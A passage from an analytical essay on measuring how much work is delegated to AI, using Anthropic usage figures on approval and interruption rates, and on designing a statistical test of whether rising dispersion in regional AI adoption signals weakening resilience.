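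Automated use is closer to delegation but not the same. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which counts as automated although it leaves Claude little to decide. The reports therefore rate autonomy separately, from 1 to 5. In the later edition, the average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programming, than in chat and a related product for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on similar tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. The ratings come from conversation records, which don't show whether someone checked the post before publishing it.

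### Closer measures

Three quantities would describe delegation more directly.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Share run without review | Tasks that AI completes unchecked / all tasks | Anthropic records automatic approval in Claude Code |
| Override rate | AI decisions that staff change or stop / AI decisions they review | Anthropic records interruptions in Claude Code |
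| Ability to revert to people | Work that staff complete without AI / normal amount of work | None of the panels |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the best published figures. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every action.

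These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, who may also differ in other ways, and Anthropic does not publish them by firm or region. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check replaced step-by-step approval as the default on several plans in August 2026. Approval rates from before and after that date are not comparable, so an analyst cannot simply extend the figures.

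The same study covered nearly a million actions that AI agents took through the API. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action individually. Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the result later, so some work that looks unsupervised may be supervised. A person can also be involved without looking closely.

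An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Suppose two firms each override 2 per cent of the AI's decisions. The AI may be wrong 2 per cent of the time at one firm, where staff catch every mistake, and 10 per cent of the time at the other, where they catch one in five. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because either the AI or the reviewers may have changed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the fall probably reflects better work by the AI, at least in part. To tell these causes apart, a firm could have specialists recheck a random sample of decisions and count the mistakes that the usual reviewers missed.

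The ability to return work to people matters most for a tipping point, but the evidence on it is the weakest. The later Economic Index edition linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Those who automated more reported learning with AI at about the same rate as everyone else. However, these are self-assessments, and Anthropic notes that they do not rule out a loss of skill. The respondents were also unrepresentative, with about 30 per cent in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US workers.

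A firm could measure this ability by switching off the AI for a day. If a team that normally resolves 500 complaints a day resolves 300 without AI, it can still do 60 per cent of the work. If a year later it resolves only 200, with the same number of staff and equally difficult complaints, the figure has fallen to 40 per cent, even though adoption has not changed. An outage at the supplier would let the firm measure this without a planned test, as long as it recorded how many complaints its staff resolved that day.

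## Testing an AI adoption panel for a warning

Because no public panel records how much work staff could do without AI, the first test will probably have to use adoption. Suppose a statistics office surveys 400 firms in each of 50 regions every quarter and publishes the share that use AI. Suppose also that this share rises in a typical region from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 50 per cent in the eleventh, and that the differences between regions grow. Whether this growth is a warning depends mainly on how much the differences would have grown anyway.

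### Ordinary diffusion as the null

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves of this kind to the use of hybrid seed in American states and farming districts, and *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) fits them to internet use in 1,647 cities. The usual formula is the logistic curve

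p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where p is the share of users, r the growth rate and m the date at which a region reaches 50 per cent. Suppose every region has the same r of 1 a year, which takes it from 1 to 99 per cent in about nine years. (The internet took an average of 16 years, so its r was about 0.57.) The regions differ only in when they started, with a standard deviation s of half a year. None of them has a tipping point.

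The slope of the curve is r × p(1 − p), so

standard deviation across regions ≈ r × p(1 − p) × s

At 10 per cent adoption this is 1 × 0.09 × 0.5, or 4.5 percentage points. At 50 per cent it is 12.5 points, so the variance, which is the square of this figure, has risen nearly eightfold. The formula treats the curve as straight across the range of regions, but an exact calculation with normally distributed start dates gives a nearly sixfold rise.

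| Adoption in the typical region | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, exact | Skewness, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 |
| 25% | 9.4 points | 9.3 points | 0.6 |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 11.8 points | 0 |
| 75% | 9.4 points | 9.3 points | −0.6 |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | −1.1 |

Skewness changes sign even when adoption follows a healthy S-curve. Early on, a few regions with a head start stretch the distribution upwards, and later a few stragglers stretch it downwards. The variance also accelerates at first, growing about sevenfold a year while adoption is very low. Bandara and colleagues' alarm is triggered by this kind of acceleration, so if applied to these percentages, it could go off when no tipping point is approaching.

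Health researchers know this pattern well. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared the use of health care by richer and poorer households in 43 countries. The gap in percentage points was small where coverage was very low or very high and largest in between. Part of this is arithmetic. If half the population is rich and half poor, and overall coverage is 90 per cent, the gap cannot exceed 20 points. But countries with similar coverage can still have very different gaps. A skilled attendant was present at about 55 per cent of births in both Malawi and Peru, yet the gap was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. So an analyst can learn something by comparing panels at the same level of adoption.

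### What a logit scale removes and what it leaves

The logit of a share is

y = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The logit transform turns the logistic curve into a straight line, y = r(t − m). If all regions share the same r, the standard deviation of y across regions stays at r × s = 0.5 at every level of adoption, where s is the standard deviation of m. The skewness of y also stays constant.

European data show how much the choice of scale matters. In 2024, 27.6 per cent of Danish firms and 3.1 per cent of Romanian firms used AI, according to ANSA's *13.5% of EU companies use AI, up 5.5%* (2025). A year later the figures were 42.0 and 5.2 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The gap widened by half in percentage points, from 24.5 to 36.8, but by only 4 per cent on the logit scale, from 2.48 to 2.58. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide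 to inequalities in health care, likewise prefers a logit-based index, though it also recommends reporting absolute and relative changes together.

The logit scale removes only the shape that all the curves share. Griliches (1960) described each area by when adoption began, how fast it rose and the level at which it stopped, and differences in the last two can still change the spread between regions over time. If growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 a year, regions that start with equal adoption will have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale after two years and 0.4 after four. Late starters may also grow faster because they can learn from others, a pattern that *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025) finds in several earlier studies.

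Differences in ceilings matter more as adoption matures. If two regions start at the same time and grow at the same rate, but level off at 60 and 90 per cent, their logits are about 0.4 apart at first and 1.8 apart at the end, even though neither region has lost stability.

### What economists learned from dispersion

Economists have long watched the spread between regions for the opposite reason, because they treat a fall in it as a sign that poorer regions are catching up. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, describe the variance of log incomes across economies with the equation

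variance this year = e^(−2β) × variance last year + variance of this year's shocks

β is the speed at which an economy returns to its long-run path, so it corresponds to the recovery rate λ. The variance eventually settles at the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − e^(−2β), so a smaller β means a larger spread, as in critical slowing down. For American states they estimated a β of about 0.02 a year, which implies a final variance about 25 times that of a single year's shocks.

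But the spread can also rise while β stays the same, if the spread started below its final value. In *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, Young, Higgins and Levy (2008) studied incomes in 3,058 American counties. Poorer counties grew faster between 1970 and 1998, yet the variance across counties rose by 12 per cent. The spread rose significantly within 24 states and fell significantly within only two. Skewness went from −0.2 to 1.7, and kurtosis tripled. An ecologist using snapshot indicators might have read these changes as a warning. Young and colleagues suggest instead that the spread began below its long-run value, or that a minority of rich counties was forming a long upper tail. Sherwood-Call's *The 1980s Divergence in State per Capita Incomes* examines a similar episode among the states, which followed decades of convergence.

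The same equation implies that a real warning arrives late, because regions that recover slowly also take a long time to spread out. Suppose regions' fluctuations have a variance of 0.010 on the logit scale and a quarterly autocorrelation of 0.6, and the recovery rate suddenly falls to a quarter of its value. The variance will eventually reach 0.040, but it is only 0.022 after six months and 0.029 after a year. A real signal can therefore be useless to a manager. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reaches that conclusion about the collapse of honey bee colonies.

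### Setting up the test

The analyst first writes down a claim that the data could contradict: regional adoption now fluctuates more around each region's own path than it did in the first five quarters, because regions recover more slowly. The claim does not mention a tipping point because slowing down and abrupt shifts do not always occur together, as Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals*.

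The variable is the logit of each region's share of AI users. Each region's baseline is its average logit over quarters 1 to 5, and the test date is quarter 11, two years after the middle of that period. The indicator is the baseline-referenced variance across the 50 regions.

Part of this variance is survey error. For n firms, the sampling variance of a logit is roughly

1 / [n × p(1 − p)]

With 400 firms, the sampling variance of the log-odds of adoption falls from 0.034 at the first quarter's 8 per cent adoption to 0.010 at 50 per cent. The standard error in percentage points rises from 1.4 to 2.5, so changing the scale also changes the direction of the bias. Averaging five quarters reduces the baseline's share of the error to 0.005.

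The table adds up the variance expected if all regions grow at the same rate, using the fluctuations described above. A typical fluctuation is then 0.1 on the logit scale, or 2.5 percentage points at 50 per cent adoption.

| Source of variance | Normal recovery | Recovery rate cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Current fluctuations | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Fluctuations left in the baseline | 0.005 | 0.005 |
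| Current survey error | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Survey error left in the baseline | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Total after subtracting survey error | 0.015 | 0.045 |

Half of the normal total is survey error. Subtracting it matters most when the size of the survey changes. If only 200 firms per region answer in quarter 11, the uncorrected total rises to 0.040 even though the regions haven't changed. An analyst with access to the firms' answers can avoid the formula by randomly splitting each region's sample into two halves, computing the differences from baseline in each half, and taking the covariance between the halves across regions. Errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they drop out on average.

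### The alarm rule

With 50 independent regions, chance pushes the uncorrected variance above 1.35 times its expected value about one time in 20. The threshold is therefore 0.030 × 1.35 = 0.041, or 0.026 after the correction. The analyst must set it before seeing quarter 11. If the survey shrinks to 200 firms in that quarter, keeping the uncorrected threshold gives a false alarm 44 per cent of the time. The correction lowers this to 10 per cent, and recalculating the threshold returns it to the original 5 per cent.

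Suppose the measured variance is 0.052, or 0.037 after the correction. That is well above 0.026. If all regions grew at the same rate, a value this high would occur in about one in 900 panels.

If growth rates differ between regions with a standard deviation of 0.05 a year, one twentieth of the average rate, the expected variance increases by (0.05 × 2)² = 0.01 over two years. The corrected threshold rises to 0.039, just above the measured value, and the chance that healthy regions would produce a variance this high goes up from one in 900 to one in 13. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured variance is lower than the analyst should expect from healthy regions.

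An office that tests every quarter needs a stricter rule. Six tests at the 5 per cent level, from quarter 6 to quarter 11, would give at least one false alarm in up to 26 per cent of healthy panels. The exact figure is lower because successive surveys share a baseline and some of the same fluctuations. The office can safely correct for this by allowing each test a false-alarm rate of 5/6 of a per cent. This raises the multiplier from 1.35 to 1.55 and lowers the chance of detecting the weaker recovery in quarter 11 from 96 to 87 per cent.

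### False alarms and detection

The next table gives the results of a single test in quarter 11. The first column of rates shows how often a healthy panel sets off an alarm at the simple threshold of 0.041. The second shows how often the test detects a 75 per cent fall in the recovery rate after the analyst resets the threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms. The calculations assume that the differences are normally distributed and that every region has average adoption.

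| Panel | False alarms with the simple threshold | Detection with the right threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 400 firms per region, equal growth rates | 5% | 96% |
| Growth rates differ by 0.05 a year | 44% | 87% |
| Growth rates differ by 0.1 a year | 99% | 58% |
| Growth rates differ by 0.2 a year | Over 99% | 19% |
| Only 100 firms per region, equal growth rates | Over 99% | 54% |
| Regions as informative as 10 independent ones | 20% | 49% |

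If recovery weakened only a year before the test, detection in the first row falls from 96 to about 80 per cent, because the fluctuations have not had time to grow.

The third row is probably the most realistic. Denmark, Romania, Sweden, Poland and Bulgaria appear in both years of the European figures above. Their adoption rates grew by between 0.29 and 0.64 on the logit scale in a year, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across the five countries. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the European Union* (Ionașcu, 2025) gives the 2024 survey's size as 157,000 firms, or about 5,800 per country. Subtracting the survey error implied by that sample size leaves a standard deviation of about 0.12. Five countries from the top and bottom of a ranking are a poor sample, and regions within one country may differ less, but assuming much less than 0.1 without evidence would be optimistic.

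The five-quarter baseline is too short to show how much growth rates vary between regions. Over that period, a single region's growth rate has a standard error of about 0.24 a year, more than twice the standard deviation of 0.1 that the analyst is trying to measure. Even with all 50 regions, the analyst would detect that variation only about one time in five. Three years of earlier surveys with the same precision would reduce the standard error to about 0.07, which is low enough to be useful. Those surveys would need more firms to reach that precision, because fewer firms used AI then and the logit of a small share is noisier.

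Convergence between regions causes the same problem as divergence, since both mean that some regions change more than others. Anthropic estimated, after correcting for noise, that gaps in Claude use between American states shrank to about 0.89 of their size each quarter. If adoption gaps in the invented panel shrank at that rate, they would be 61 per cent smaller after two years. With an initial standard deviation of 0.5, this would add (0.61 × 0.5)² = 0.09 to the baseline-referenced variance, three times as much as the weaker recovery adds, while the ordinary variance of the logits would fall.

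### Simulating the null

Real regions have unequal samples, and their differences rarely follow a neat bell curve. Simulation handles both:

1. Give each simulated region a start date, growth rate and ceiling drawn from the ranges that earlier data support.
2. Add fluctuations with a constant recovery rate, including shocks that reach several regions at once.
3. Draw the number of AI users from the region's actual sample size for each quarter.
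4. Run the complete analysis on the simulated survey, including the baseline and the correction for survey error.
5. Record the highest ratio of the indicator to its usual value for the quarter, over all the quarters in which the office would have tested.
6. Repeat 10,000 times and set the threshold at the value that 5 per cent of the runs exceed.
7. Repeat with a recovery rate that falls, and count how many runs cross the threshold.

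With 10,000 runs, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the assumptions in the first two steps are a bigger concern than the number of runs. If earlier data can't give a precise estimate of the spread of growth rates, the analyst should repeat the exercise for several values and report an alarm only if it still holds at the largest plausible one.

Reporting results at a single threshold also hides the trade-off between detecting slowdowns and raising false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. In the invented panel, detecting nine out of ten real slowdowns means a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent if growth rates are equal, but 34 per cent if they differ by 0.1 a year. A ministry might accept 34 per cent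 if it would respond with a cheap follow-up survey, but would not if it planned to restrict AI use.

If the analyst picked the panel because a region had already collapsed, the analyst must select the simulated panels in the same way. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that simulated populations that collapsed by chance can give a false warning signal, and matching the selection accounts for this.

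Crossing the threshold rules out only the simulated null. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that a rejection can have many different causes, and advises building more of the data's known properties into the null. In this panel, those properties are adoption ceilings, late starters that catch up and changes in the survey, all of which can widen the gaps between stable regions.

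### How the test fails

| What goes wrong | How it shows in the data | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary S-curve | Variance in points rises until about half of firms use AI, then falls; skewness changes sign | Repeat the test on the logit scale |
| Different growth rates | Baseline-referenced variance grows with the square of time | Correlate regions' changes in two separate periods |
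| Different ceilings | Logits spread apart as regions level off | Add ceilings to the simulated null |
| Regions catching up | Ordinary logit variance falls while baseline-referenced variance rises | Plot the two together |
| Fewer survey answers | Variance jumps when the sample shrinks | Compare random halves of each region's sample |
| New question wording | Shares jump in a single survey round, more in some regions than others | Ask both versions at the same time |
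| Shared shock | Many regions depart and return together | Compare regions the shock did not reach |
| Repeated testing | One quarter crosses the threshold and the next does not | Include every test in the simulation |
| All regions slowing together | Variance hardly moves while the average drifts | Follow the average, and time its return after dated shocks |
| Recent loss of recovery | Variance rises but stays below the threshold | Time recoveries after the next outage |

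The check for growth rates works because a region that grows fast in one year should also grow fast in another, whereas a temporary fluctuation tends to reverse. But the check is weak in a panel this size. If growth rates differ by 0.1 a year, the correlation between changes over quarters 1 to 5 and changes over quarters 7 to 11 should be only about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.14.

### The least a panel must contain

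On these figures, an alarm deserves attention only if the panel has about 50 regions with largely independent fluctuations, at least 400 firms in each, and a published sample size for every quarter. The survey question has to stay the same for about five years, three to measure how growth rates differ and two to look for a change. The U.S. Census Bureau has not yet kept one wording of its AI question for more than 26 months. The analyst also needs the dates of outages, price changes and model releases, and has to publish the threshold before the test.

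The panel measures only adoption, so at least some firms in each region should also record how much work their staff complete when the AI is unavailable. If the variance between regions crosses the threshold and these firms also take progressively longer to catch up after comparable outages, both results would support the claim that recovery is weakening.
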